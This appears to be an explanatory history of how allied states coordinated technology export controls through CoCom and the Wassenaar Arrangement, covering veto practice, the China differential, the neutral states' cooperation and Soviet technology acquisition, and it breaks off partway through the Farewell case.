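# CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: how allied states have coordinated technology export controls, and proposals for a regime among chip-producing states

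## Why export controls need a coalition

Export controls are government rules on selling certain goods, software and technical know-how abroad. Since the late 1940s the United States and its allies have used them in peacetime, mainly to keep rivals from improving their armed forces with foreign technology. One government's controls bind only the sellers within its reach, and most advanced goods have sellers elsewhere. Groups of states have therefore tried to restrict the same items together. The two main attempts are the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and still exists. Since 2022 governments and analysts have been looking for ways to supplement Wassenaar, especially for computer chips and the machines that make them.

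Export controls differ from trade sanctions, at least in principle. Bromley and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients, whereas sanctions single out a state or buyer to change its behaviour. The distinction has never been that clear in practice. CoCom was an export control regime, but it had named targets from the start.

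### Dual-use items, control lists and licences

Allies argue mostly about dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, and seldom about whether to keep tanks and missiles from an adversary. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), written for the US Congress, gives jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as examples. "Technology" here means know-how, such as a design or a manufacturing recipe, rather than the product made with it. The European Union's rules, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, accordingly cover a researcher who sends controlled software abroad electronically as well as a firm that ships physical goods.

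A control list sets out the items that exporters may send abroad only with a government licence. Its entries tend to describe items by technical specifications, such as how precisely a machine cuts, so one model can need a licence while a slightly weaker one does not. The EU list includes nuclear materials, electronics, computers, lasers, ships and aircraft engines. It needs regular updates because a specification that was at the forefront of military technology ten years ago may describe an ordinary office product today. EU exporters also need permission to sell an unlisted dual-use item if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

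Listed items can still be exported under an export licence, which is the government's permission to send them abroad. The simplest licence covers one item, one buyer and one stated use, and licences may carry conditions. In the EU, each member state's authorities issue licences, and the exporter must tell them who will use the item, where and for what. The EU also has general authorisations that let exporters sell to close partners, such as Japan or the United States, without applying for an individual licence.

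The American procedure shows what a licensing decision involves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, receives the application and considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Under BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the bureau has nine days to approve the application, warn the exporter that it means to refuse, ask for missing information, return the papers because the sale needs no licence, or refer the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that gives no reasoned recommendation in that time counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a higher committee and then to a review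 board, both of which decide by majority vote, and finally to the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, not counting the time taken by some steps, including consultation with foreign governments where an international regime requires it.

*Export Controls* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 37,943 license applications processed in 2023, up from 24,782 in 2013. The division that reviews them had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. In 2023 the bureau also made 1,509 end-use checks, in which officials verify before or after shipment that a foreign buyer is genuine and is using the goods as promised. Most buyers are therefore never inspected, and licensing officers rely heavily on documents.

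This procedure always ends in a decision, even if it is slow or thinly staffed, because the President can settle any dispute between departments. When two governments disagree, no one has the authority to settle the dispute for them.

### One buyer, two suppliers

Suppose firms in two countries, A and B, make equivalent machine tools that can shape turbine blades for power stations or fighter aircraft. A buyer in a third country wants one. Country A's government suspects a military purpose and refuses the licence, so the buyer goes to the firm in B, whose government approves the sale. The buyer's armed forces are no worse off than if A had granted the licence, but A's firm has lost the order to B's firm, and probably the spare parts and servicing that go with it.

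B's sale is an example of undercutting, in which one member of a group of suppliers sells a buyer something that another member has refused to sell it. A supplier coalition, the group of states that together make a technology and try to restrict its sale, exists largely to prevent undercutting.

B may have allowed the sale for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Perhaps B's officials never learned of A's refusal, in which case a message from A might have been enough. They may have shared A's suspicion but doubted that A would hold firm, and seen no point in turning down an order that A's firm would take next month. In that case a message isn't enough, and B needs some assurance that A is bound too. Or B may have judged the buyer harmless. Neither information nor assurance would then help, and A would have to persuade B, pressure it, or have the right to stop the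 sale.

A 1978 case came close to this pattern. That July, President Carter refused on political grounds to license the American firm Sperry-Univac to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they found the decision bewildering. Carter reversed it in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm, so TASS got a computer from a US ally and fellow CoCom member.

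The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the statute behind present US controls on dual-use items, includes a finding that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping those items from their end users. Such controls can still have some effect. Casey (2023) points out in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service report, that even a lone refusal removes one seller from the market and may raise the price the buyer pays. But this achieves little for a government that wanted to deny the buyer the item altogether.

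A country that refuses a sale can also lose later business. Foreign customers may come to regard its firms as unreliable, and a determined buyer may build its own industry, which then competes with the firms that once supplied it. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that American controls on space technology had encouraged foreign rivals in this way, though Casey notes that some analysts dispute the finding. Nobody has measured the total cost well. In 2000 the Congressional Research Service surveyed earlier studies and found estimates of the direct loss from US export controls ranging from 0.007 to 0.2 per cent of national output. The longer-run effects were even more uncertain.

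An export control meant to deny a technology to another country depends on what other suppliers do. When the modern American system took shape after the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and in some sectors the only one. That position eroded as European and Japanese industry recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and by 1969 Congress required the President to consider whether other countries could supply an item before restricting it. Even a sole supplier needs some help from abroad, since a customer in a friendly country can resell what it bought. A government may still restrict first and recruit partners later, as the United States did with chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Some controls do not depend on a coalition. If a government wants to keep its own firms out of a trade it finds repugnant, a rival's sale does not defeat the purpose. Casey's example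 is the 1974 American restriction on selling voice-print analysers to governments that imprisoned dissidents.

A country with enough leverage can apply its own export rules to goods or firms in other countries instead of seeking agreement. This is called extraterritorial control. In the example, A might declare that B's firm also needs a licence from A, because B's machine contains A's components or because B's engineers designed it with A's software. The United States has long done this. In the 1970s a French company that had bought a controlled American item had to apply to Washington before reselling it, just as an American company would, and the 2018 statute directs the President to control re-exports by foreign as well as American persons. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States goes further and claims control over foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Such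 controls can stop a sale that an ally would have allowed, but they also take the decision away from that ally, and allied governments have resented them for as long as they have existed.

### List, licence and enforcement

Governments that coordinate by agreement rather than compulsion have three things to agree on. The first is which items need a licence. If country A controls a machine tool and country B does not, B's firms can ship it without one. The second is which licences to grant. Even with identical lists, A and B can undercut each other, because listing an item only requires exporters to apply, and B can approve a sale that A turned down. The third is enforcement, which includes inspecting shipments, investigating firms and punishing those that sell without permission. Common lists and licensing decisions achieve little if smugglers in B face a trivial fine.

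The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls on national security grounds work when they focus on items of real military or intelligence value, when allied countries adopt them with common policy objectives, and when all those countries enforce and update them predictably (CNAS 2020).

Both CoCom and Wassenaar have worked by consensus, meaning that every member must agree, but the effect has differed greatly between them because it depends on what the members are deciding. When they decide what belongs on the control list, a single objector can keep a new item off it, leaving its own firms and everyone else's free to sell that item. An objector can also keep an old item on the list after the others have lost interest in it. When the members decide on a sale, the sale is prohibited unless they all agree to it, so a single objector can block the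 export.

CoCom required consensus among its members both on the list and on any exception for a particular sale of an embargoed item. Wassenaar requires consensus on the list but leaves each licence to the member whose firm wants to export. In the two-supplier example, if B wanted to sell the tool while it was under embargo, A could have blocked the sale under CoCom's rules but could only have objected under Wassenaar's.

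Enforcement has stayed national. CoCom's members consulted one another about it, but only national law could punish a firm. Neither CoCom nor Wassenaar rests on a treaty, and Casey describes all such coordination as informal because no member has made a legally binding international commitment. CoCom's members therefore had only a political obligation to respect a veto, and could ignore one without breaking international law. The comparison with Wassenaar depends as much on how far they honoured vetoes as on the written rules.

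### CoCom and Wassenaar

The United States, Britain and France conceived CoCom after the Second World War, and the members settled its framework in November 1949. It began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the three founders, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen. All but Japan and Australia belonged to NATO. Its controls targeted the Soviet Union, its allies, China and other communist states. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the listed technology, stayed outside CoCom but cooperated informally. The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, after the Cold War had ended.

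Governments agreed to set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, in the Dutch town it is named after. It started in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42, according to its *About Us* page, including India, South Africa, Mexico and most of Europe. It covers conventional arms and dual-use items, and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Three similar regimes cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. Wassenaar has no named target, and its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and sensitive technology anywhere. Its members exchange reports on certain sales and refusals. China has applied to join but is not a member.

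### Who supplies chips and chipmaking equipment

Advanced chips depend on an unusually small group of suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC leads in manufacturing the most advanced processors, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are the main makers of high-end memory. American firms design many of the chips, and Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) stresses their strength in design software and in the machines that make, inspect and test semiconductors. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon, using mirrors and lasers from German firms. Tokyo Electron is among Japan's leading makers of chipmaking equipment. All of these places except Taiwan belong to Wassenaar. Russia also belongs and has a full say over what goes on Wassenaar's control list, though it makes neither leading chips nor the tools for them.

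## 1949–1978: How CoCom worked

The United States controlled trade with the Soviet bloc before CoCom existed. On 17 December 1947 the National Security Council decided to control exports to the bloc if the goods were scarce at home or would add to the bloc's military strength. The Commerce Department began licensing exports to Europe on 1 March 1948, and later that month the Cabinet told officials to seek matching controls from Canada and Western Europe, the main alternative suppliers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's secret staff study *The Consultative Group* (1955) traces what followed month by month.

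At first American officials negotiated with European governments one at a time, through the missions that ran Marshall Plan aid. Britain and France drew up a joint list in early 1949, based on the American lists but much less comprehensive. By the middle of the year the Americans had decided they needed a common forum, and in October delegates from six countries met informally in Paris. They formed a ministerial Consultative Group to set policy. In January 1950 the Group agreed to set up a permanent Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to do the daily work. The Committee first met that February, although American officials later dated its operations from 1 January. The Consultative Group seldom met, and it died out after France withdrew from NATO's military structure and declined to appoint a new chairman. The name CoCom came to refer to the whole organisation.

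Portugal joined CoCom in 1952, and Greece and Turkey in 1953. Japan had probably joined by November 1952, when a subsidiary committee that included it as one of five permanent members first met, though American accounts usually give 1953. Denmark, Belgium and France had pressed for Japanese membership from 1951 against American resistance, according to Jacqueline McGlade's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala (2005), *East-West Trade and the Cold War*. After joining, Japan sided with the Scandinavians, and later with Britain and France, against tight limits on selling and repairing ships.

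### An agreement nobody wrote down

In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CoCom's founders ever had a written understanding. It concluded that they had most likely made a "gentlemen's agreement" that each government would follow, in its own licensing, whatever rules the group adopted unanimously. Formally, CoCom's decisions were only recommendations.

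European governments had reasons to want CoCom kept secret. Several doubted in 1949 that the embargo was legal, and many were following neutral policies that membership seemed to threaten. According to Lind and Mastanduno, some also wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a view that publicity might have driven some members out, through domestic pressure or because the controls did not fit their national laws. Secrecy lasted long after the founding. In October 1968 a British member of parliament asked what the United States had done to stop British firms selling computers to Eastern Europe. The minister, Tony Benn, answered that it would not be appropriate to reveal the position of individual countries (Hansard, 1968). A decade later the US President advised Congress against a more formal organisation, saying that some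 members might find it difficult or impossible to take part, according to a special report printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978).

Since CoCom could not punish anyone, its members relied on paperwork to catch diversions. The most important document was the import certificate. If a Belgian firm ordered a controlled American machine, the Belgian government certified that the machine would enter Belgium and come under Belgian export controls, and a second document verified delivery. The American authorities could then be fairly sure that the machine had not gone straight on to Prague. A separate certificate covered goods passing through a member country on their way to the bloc. By mid-1955, the United States, Canada and Britain had also begun to regulate deals that their own nationals arranged for goods located in other countries.

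### Three lists and three grades

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members seldom quarrelled about weapons or reactors. They quarrelled about the industrial list, which held the dual-use items and had three grades:

- International List I held embargoed items, which no member would sell to a communist country unless CoCom granted an exception.
- International List II held items that members could sell up to a fixed quantity, expressed as a value or a number of units. Anything above it needed an exception.
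- International List III held items that members could sell freely, provided that they kept watch on the end use and reported the sale to CoCom.

List I had ten groups, including metalworking machinery, electronics, precision instruments and rubber. CoCom never published it, but anyone could work out most of it from the American control list, which marked the items that the United States controlled alone. The remaining items were in effect CoCom's list. Britain printed its own version. *Swimming with the coelacanth*, a 2024 study of British government archives, describes the 1966 edition, which took up fifteen pages of fine print in the *Board of Trade Journal*. The edition included a warning in bold type to manufacturers not to reveal know-how about embargoed equipment to visiting technicians and students from the listed countries.

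By the 1970s the members had agreed on three tests for embargoing an item. An item qualified if its main peacetime use was in developing, making or using arms, if a buyer could extract militarily significant technology from it, or if it had military significance and the communist countries were short of it. The tests left much room for dispute, particularly the last, since almost any advanced industrial product has some military significance.

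Members could propose a change at any time, but most changes came in general reviews every three or four years. Governments filed proposals four months before a review began, and others could then file counterproposals. Delegates worked through the list in two rounds, and the agreed changes took effect 60 days after the review ended. Every change required consensus, so any member could keep an item under embargo. However, if an item had been in commercial use in the West for five years, a proposal to remove it from the list succeeded automatically unless a member filed a counterproposal. Filing one was easy, and British electronics firms complained that integrated circuits would stay on the list until they were as common as lamps.

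Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted their figures in 1979:

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| September 1972 | 151 |
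| March 1976 | 149 |

The embargo list tripled during the Korean War, and the members then cut it heavily in two steps. In the August 1954 revision, they also cut the quantity-controlled list from about 90 items to about 20 and the watched list from about 100 to about 60. McGlade's figure of more than 450 items at the peak probably includes all three lists.

The small changes in the number of entries after 1958 are much weaker evidence of how much CoCom controlled, because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry. In January 1978, the US Commerce Department rewrote its own list in CoCom's format, cutting it from more than 700 entries to about 200 without reducing the kinds of goods controlled. Most changes in CoCom's later reviews updated technical descriptions, and a new speed limit for computers could free or restrict far more trade than deleting an entry.

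### The case of two British computers

Members could ask for exceptions to the embargo on List I items. In 1970 International Computers Limited (ICL), a merger of nearly all the British computer makers, wanted to sell two of its 1906A computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov in the Soviet Union. The order was worth over £5 million.

A firm in ICL's position had to apply to its own government rather than to CoCom. If the government chose to put the case forward, its delegation in Paris submitted an exception request. The other governments studied the machine's performance, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get something similar from outside CoCom. The main question was whether the risk of diversion to significant military use was minimal. Under rules the members negotiated in 1973, they had 18 days from submission to decide. If a government had no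 answer by then, the case came back two weeks later, then weekly for as long as the submitting government allowed.

Delegates considered requests at a weekly meeting in Paris. A delegate could approve a request, object to all of it, object to particular components, or reserve an opinion while the home government decided. A request succeeded only when every member that wished to express a view had said it had no objection. Each member could therefore veto individual sales of embargoed items by the others.

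Like CoCom itself, the American government decided on requests by unanimity. The State Department passed each foreign request to Defense, Commerce and other departments, with the CIA advising. If officials could not agree, the dispute went to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. State could not reply to CoCom in Paris until the departments agreed, so a single American department could hold up a British sale that nobody else opposed.

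The United States vetoed the Serpukhov sale in 1970 because the machines contained American components, according to the British archives. Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the matter with President Nixon that December, and Nixon promised to have it re-examined. When nothing happened, Heath sent a personal message reminding Nixon of his earlier remark that such a sale mattered much more to the smaller British economy than to the American one. On 12 May 1971 Nixon replied that an arrangement "should be possible", according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971). On 2 July Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection and that the contract would carry conditions (Hansard, 1971).

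Nixon gave up his objection to one sale. In return, he asked for and gained Britain's support for continued "tight controls" on computers and computer technology in the coming review of the list, which governed all other sales.

British ministers had also thought about ignoring a veto. In late 1969, ICL was seeking approval for two other computers, one for the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, and Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted maximum pressure on Washington. If the Americans still refused, a Cabinet committee was to consider exporting the machines anyway. British diplomats thought the United States would give way rather than risk the whole control system. France went further. It wanted a French company to export computers to Eastern Europe and build them there, and it went ahead with the Romanian part of the plan without CoCom's approval.

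### How often members used the veto

CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, at current prices. Computers accounted for more than half of the value. Exports from CoCom countries to the embargoed destinations rose from $4 billion in 1965 to $32 billion in 1975, and exceptions made up less than one per cent of that trade.

According to the President's special report, CoCom decided 867 requests in 1977, approving 836 and refusing 31. Governments withdrew another 44. The refusal rate was under 4 per cent, or about 8 per cent if withdrawals are counted as refusals. (The Office of Technology Assessment put the approvals at 886, but 836 fits the other totals.) Refused sales averaged about $600,000, compared with $256,000 for approved ones.

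Every CoCom member had the right to veto a transaction, but in 1977 the United States was practically the only one that used it. It formally objected in 30 cases worth just under $18.8 million, while all 31 refusals together came to $19 million. Most of its objections concerned fairly small sales of advanced integrated circuits, precision electronic test equipment or sophisticated computer peripherals. The larger sales it opposed included three transfers of manufacturing technology: a $5.6 million sale to the Soviet Union of equipment and know-how for making power transistors, a plan to equip Romania to make integrated circuits, and a sale to Hungary of the means to make radio link equipment. It also objected to four shipments of nickel powder, which it thought too easy to divert.

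The United States also requested the most exceptions. It submitted 2,178 of the 4,423 requests that CoCom approved between 1971 and 1975, and 500 of the 1,035 approved in 1978. In 1977 its share was 43 per cent by number but only about a quarter by value, and West Germany's approved sales were worth more. Much of the pattern probably arose because American firms led the world in computers, the goods that most often needed exceptions. The allies complained that the United States, the strictest member, seemed to be using the embargo for its own commercial advantage. The President told Congress that the complaint was understandable, but he denied any such intent.

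A refusal rate of 4 per cent understates the effect of the veto. Firms had little reason to pursue sales they expected the Americans to block, and governments revised many requests during review to meet objections. Delay added to this effect. The GAO examined 76 requests that CoCom had settled in the second half of 1977, including every rejection and withdrawal. Among the rejected, withdrawn and long-pending cases for which it had records, the United States had reserved its opinion for an average of 85 days, while the slowest other member had taken about two. In the first half of 1977, the United States was ready on the first discussion date for only 41 of 202 requests. In five of the longest cases, however, the submitting governments contributed to the delay by taking between 85 and 266 days to supply essential data missing from the original request.

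Besides its veto, the United States had influence through its re-export licences. In the GAO's sample, 28 of the 76 requests involved American parts or technology and so also needed one of these licences. Those requests took 189 days on average, compared with 57 for the others. At least three member governments would not consider a national licence until the firm had obtained the American one. Because the United States could have stopped these sales through extraterritorial control, without vetoing them in CoCom, it is hard to tell how much of CoCom's restraint came from the unanimity rule.

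Members could export some embargoed items without a vote and notify CoCom afterwards. These were spare parts, goods of small value, equipment for temporary demonstrations and the less powerful items on the list. By the late 1970s these sales came to roughly $100 million a year, compared with about $200 million through exception requests. A government could also read a list entry narrowly and decide that a product fell outside it. When an ally's reading differed from the American one, the United States sometimes prevailed, but at other times the members restored a common interpretation by relaxing the embargo.

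### The stricter embargo on China

The clearest test of the unanimity rule came over China. In November 1952, during the Korean War, the Consultative Group set up a China Committee (ChinCom), with Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States as permanent members. It administered a special list of items that members could sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. The gap between the two sets of controls, known as the China differential, widened in August 1954, when members cut the lists for the Soviet bloc but not those for China.

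A stricter embargo on China made sense while Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, but it became harder to defend after the 1953 armistice. A European firm could sell an item to Eastern Europe, and a buyer there could ship it on to China. Japanese firms, whose natural market was China, remained shut out while their European competitors gained from the 1954 cuts. U.S. Department of Commerce officials who reviewed the system in June 1955 expected an "insistent clamor" for relaxation once tensions in Asia eased.

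In 1957 Britain decided on its own to apply to China the same controls that it applied to the Soviet bloc. The GAO reported in 1979, without naming Britain, that the other members went along because they believed they had no alternative. The stricter controls on China ended, and ChinCom ceased to function as a separate body. Under the rules the United States could have withheld consent indefinitely. But once a major supplier was selling, the other members' firms stood to lose orders and the stricter embargo denied China little. The unanimity rule protected a control only while every important supplier thought it worth observing, or was at least unwilling to break openly with the others.

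### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and outside CoCom, could have undermined the embargo because their industries had survived the Second World War intact and made many of the listed items. In the early 1950s Czechoslovak buyers tried hard to obtain through them what CoCom countries would no longer sell. Neutral supply also affected what CoCom listed, because European members were reluctant to embargo anything that a communist buyer could get from a neutral country.

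Neither country would join CoCom, but each reached a quiet understanding with the Americans. Jensen-Eriksen (2019) reconstructs both from archives in *No room for neutrality?*. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to prevent the re-export of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted limits on Swedish-made goods, and it delayed and restricted supplies of strategic materials until the Swedes gave way. In June 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, and the Swedish official Dag Hammarskjöld, later UN Secretary-General, unofficially agreed that Sweden would avoid selling its own strategic goods to socialist countries where possible. The ball-bearing maker SKF, which had come under direct American pressure, restricted its sales to the East more than its competitors in CoCom countries did.

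Switzerland first offered to hold its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at the level of 1949–50, so that its firms would not profit from CoCom's restrictions. Britain and France were satisfied with this offer, but the United States was not and blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods. In July 1951 the Swiss accepted the oral Hotz-Linder agreement, named after its negotiators, to cut many of these exports to an "essential" minimum. Their controls remained somewhat looser than CoCom's. Jensen-Eriksen thinks fear of American retaliation does not explain all of this cooperation, since a British diplomat of the time also thought the Swiss "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians".

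### Why the members stayed

Historians have used the same two explanations, pressure and shared fear, for why the members themselves cooperated. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson attributed their cooperation to pressure in *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968), the first comprehensive study of the embargo. He argued that the Europeans depended on the United States and feared losing its aid. The figures below are his, as the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted them, with exports and imports added together.

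| Year | US economic aid to Western Europe ($ billion) | US military aid ($ billion) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | none | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.8 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was more than three times as large as all of the region's trade with the East, and the embargo touched only part of that trade. A government that gave up the aid to keep its strategic exports would have lost far more than it gained. By 1955 trade exceeded aid, and most of the aid was military. Withholding it would have weakened the alliance that the embargo was supposed to protect, so the threat to do so was less believable.

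The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, provided for cutting off American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. In December 1951 the United States informed 61 aid recipients of its terms. The United States never cut off aid under the Act, though its handling of exceptions suggests that some allies tested the threat. The President could let aid continue if ending it would clearly harm American security, and he could justify this by citing an exception granted in CoCom. The Americans therefore sometimes consented to an ally's sale so that they would not have to cut off its aid. The Act may still have deterred some sales, because the State Department published the details of every such decision in an annual report to Congress.

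Adler-Karlsson had no access to confidential government papers. Later historians who did, among them Alan Dobson, Ian Jackson and Tor Egil Førland, found that the United States was less able to coerce its allies than he had supposed, and that Britain and France were better able to moderate the controls. The timing of American aid supports their view. Aid to Western Europe still exceeded the region's trade with the Eastern bloc when the members made their deepest cut to the lists in August 1954, and it was still substantial when Britain broke with the United States over China. Pressure probably did much to start the embargo, but it can't explain another two decades of cooperation after the aid had dwindled.

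American officials of the time gave more weight to a common enemy. The Commerce Department's 1955 study acknowledged that postwar poverty and Marshall Plan aid had helped, but held that CoCom existed chiefly because its members shared the aim of the embargo, some of them reluctantly, and because the United States had worked hard to persuade them. These officials had an interest in thinking so, but they were writing in secret for their own government, and they reported the allies' resentment. At a meeting in July 1954, Denmark complained strongly about American commercial policy, arguing that the United States gave up little by cutting its trade with the East, while its tariffs and purchasing rules kept out goods from allies that gave up more.

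A shared threat may explain why the allies wanted some embargo, but they disagreed about how wide it should be. The 1955 study found that they accepted controls on goods of direct military importance and generally rejected them on goods that merely supported the bloc's industry. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* describes CoCom's first decade as the rise and demise of economic warfare, an attempt to weaken the adversary's whole economy, and the years from 1958 to 1968 as the consolidation of a strategic embargo, which withholds only items of military importance. On this reading, CoCom survived partly because the United States gave up the broader aim. The cuts of 1954 and 1958 fit this reading well, as does the trouble that came later, when computers and integrated circuits spread through civilian industry and a list of military technology began to cover ordinary commercial goods again.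 In 1971 the Americans refused to let the British firm Ferranti build a chip factory in Poland. Ferranti warned that it might have to stop making microelectronics, with the loss of 1,500 jobs, and there was talk of CoCom's collapse.

Even then the British did not leave. One official in Paris likened CoCom to a coelacanth, the fish once thought extinct, and wondered whether it was worth the effort. Others in London argued for staying because the alternative was a "general free-for-all" in which British firms would have to match whatever their competitors sold, and officials could not assume that other governments would be as scrupulous as their own. Any two rival suppliers face this problem of assurance. A case in the President's 1978 report shows CoCom partners solving it without a vote. The United States had refused a licence because the buyer was an institute engaged in highly strategic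 research, and the American firm suspected that competitors elsewhere in the West would take the order. Washington consulted the other governments whose firms could have supplied the equipment, and became reasonably confident that they would not.

The members' confidence in one another depended on knowing what the others were selling, and by the late 1970s their records were poor. Each member was supposed to report monthly on the embargoed items it had exported without a vote. Since 1972 only the major participants had done so, and the GAO found their reports 18 months overdue on average. The American government gave only a cursory look to the reports it received.

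## 1976–1986: Soviet acquisition, the pipeline dispute and attempts to tighten CoCom

By the mid-1970s some American officials doubted that export controls restricted the right things. Trade with the Soviet Union had grown under détente, and some of it was in dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools. In 1975 the Defense Department convened a panel under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments to study the problem. The panel's report, usually called the Bucy Report, was published in February 1976 and shaped American policy for the next decade.

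### Know-how instead of products

Bucy's panel reasoned that knowing how to make a product helps an adversary more than the product itself. A Soviet institute that bought a Western computer had one machine that would soon be out of date, whereas a ministry that bought a computer factory, with the production recipes and training, could make computers for years and might learn to design better ones. According to Wallerstein's 1982 summary of the report in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, the panel wanted controls to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, on "keystone" equipment for making, inspecting and testing other goods, and on products that could not be used or maintained without sophisticated know-how. Ordinary products mattered less, unless they had direct military value.

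The panel also thought it mattered how know-how was transferred. It considered a training programme or a turnkey plant, which the seller builds and hands over in working order, far more consequential than a trade fair or a shipment of finished goods. The aim was to preserve lead time, the number of years by which the United States was ahead in technologies that mattered to its forces. The panel did not expect to keep any technology from the Soviet Union for ever.

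This could have shortened the control lists, since governments could have freed many products while guarding the processes behind them, but the opposite happened. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, which was also meant to guide American proposals for CoCom's lists. The first public version, in October 1980, included videodisk recording, polymeric materials and dozens of other entries just as broad. Gustafson (1981), in the RAND Corporation study *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, thought the whole Commerce Department would have been too small to administer controls on everything on the list. He traced the problem to the idea itself, because almost any advanced industrial technique has military relevance once officials look past the weapon to the skills and materials needed to make it.

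The critical technologies approach blurred the distinction most allies drew between military and ordinary industrial goods, and the allies had more trade to lose than the United States. American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union came to $183 million in 1979, about a tenth of the advanced machinery and equipment the Soviet Union imported from West Germany, France and Japan combined. Gustafson judged the chances of winning much allied support for wider controls "small and growing smaller".

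A dispute over computers had already shown how hard it would be to tighten CoCom's control list. In 1978 the United States proposed stricter limits on array transform processors, which speed up signal processing and are used in both oil exploration and submarine detection. The other members did not agree, mainly because the United States would not relax controls on general-purpose computers in return, according to the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, prepared for an interagency group in 1982. Changes to the list required consensus, so a member that wanted a new control had to offer the others something in exchange.

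### The ball-bearing grinders

Critics of the existing controls often cited a sale that the American government had approved. In August 1972, after much internal argument, the Commerce Department licensed the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont to sell the Soviet Union 168 precision machines for making miniature ball bearings. These bearings have many civilian uses but are also essential to the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was among those who linked these missiles to the sale.

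By 1981 the intelligence agencies officially held that the grinders had arrived too late to be crucial to those missiles. The Soviet Union had already bought similar machines from non-American makers, and some American firms were themselves using Japanese grinders more advanced than Bryant's. A US refusal would therefore have done little unless Japan and the other suppliers had refused too. Some defence officials still believed that the machines were improving Soviet guidance systems.

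Gustafson traced what happened next through Soviet newspapers. The Ilyich machine-tool factory in Leningrad had tried and failed to build high-precision grinders in the late 1950s, and in 1971 the leadership decided to try again. By about 1974 the factory had six machines side by side: two Bryants, two exact copies and two of its own design. It had made 53 of the new machines by 1977, and output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979. Soviet writers claimed that these machines matched or beat Western ones and had made further imports unnecessary.

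If the newspapers were right, the American machines gave Soviet engineers something to copy and a standard to meet. But the decisive change came when the Soviet leadership gave the project money, priority and a body that could make separate institutes work together. The leadership decided to do this before the Bryant sale, at the height of détente, so fear of an embargo does not explain the decision.

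### The Farewell papers

The West gained much better evidence of Soviet methods in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov began passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. Vetrov was an officer in Directorate T, the arm of the KGB that collected foreign science and technology. His documents covered the plans, organisation and finances of the Soviet effort. The Office of the Secretary of Defense made much of their content public in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

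The Soviet Union had two acquisition programmes. In the first, weapons designers in twelve industrial ministries sent requests to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK). The Commission approved them, set a budget and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, allied East European services or civilian bodies such as the Academy of Sciences. It had about half a billion roubles a year for this, equivalent to some $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. The collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved five years of development.

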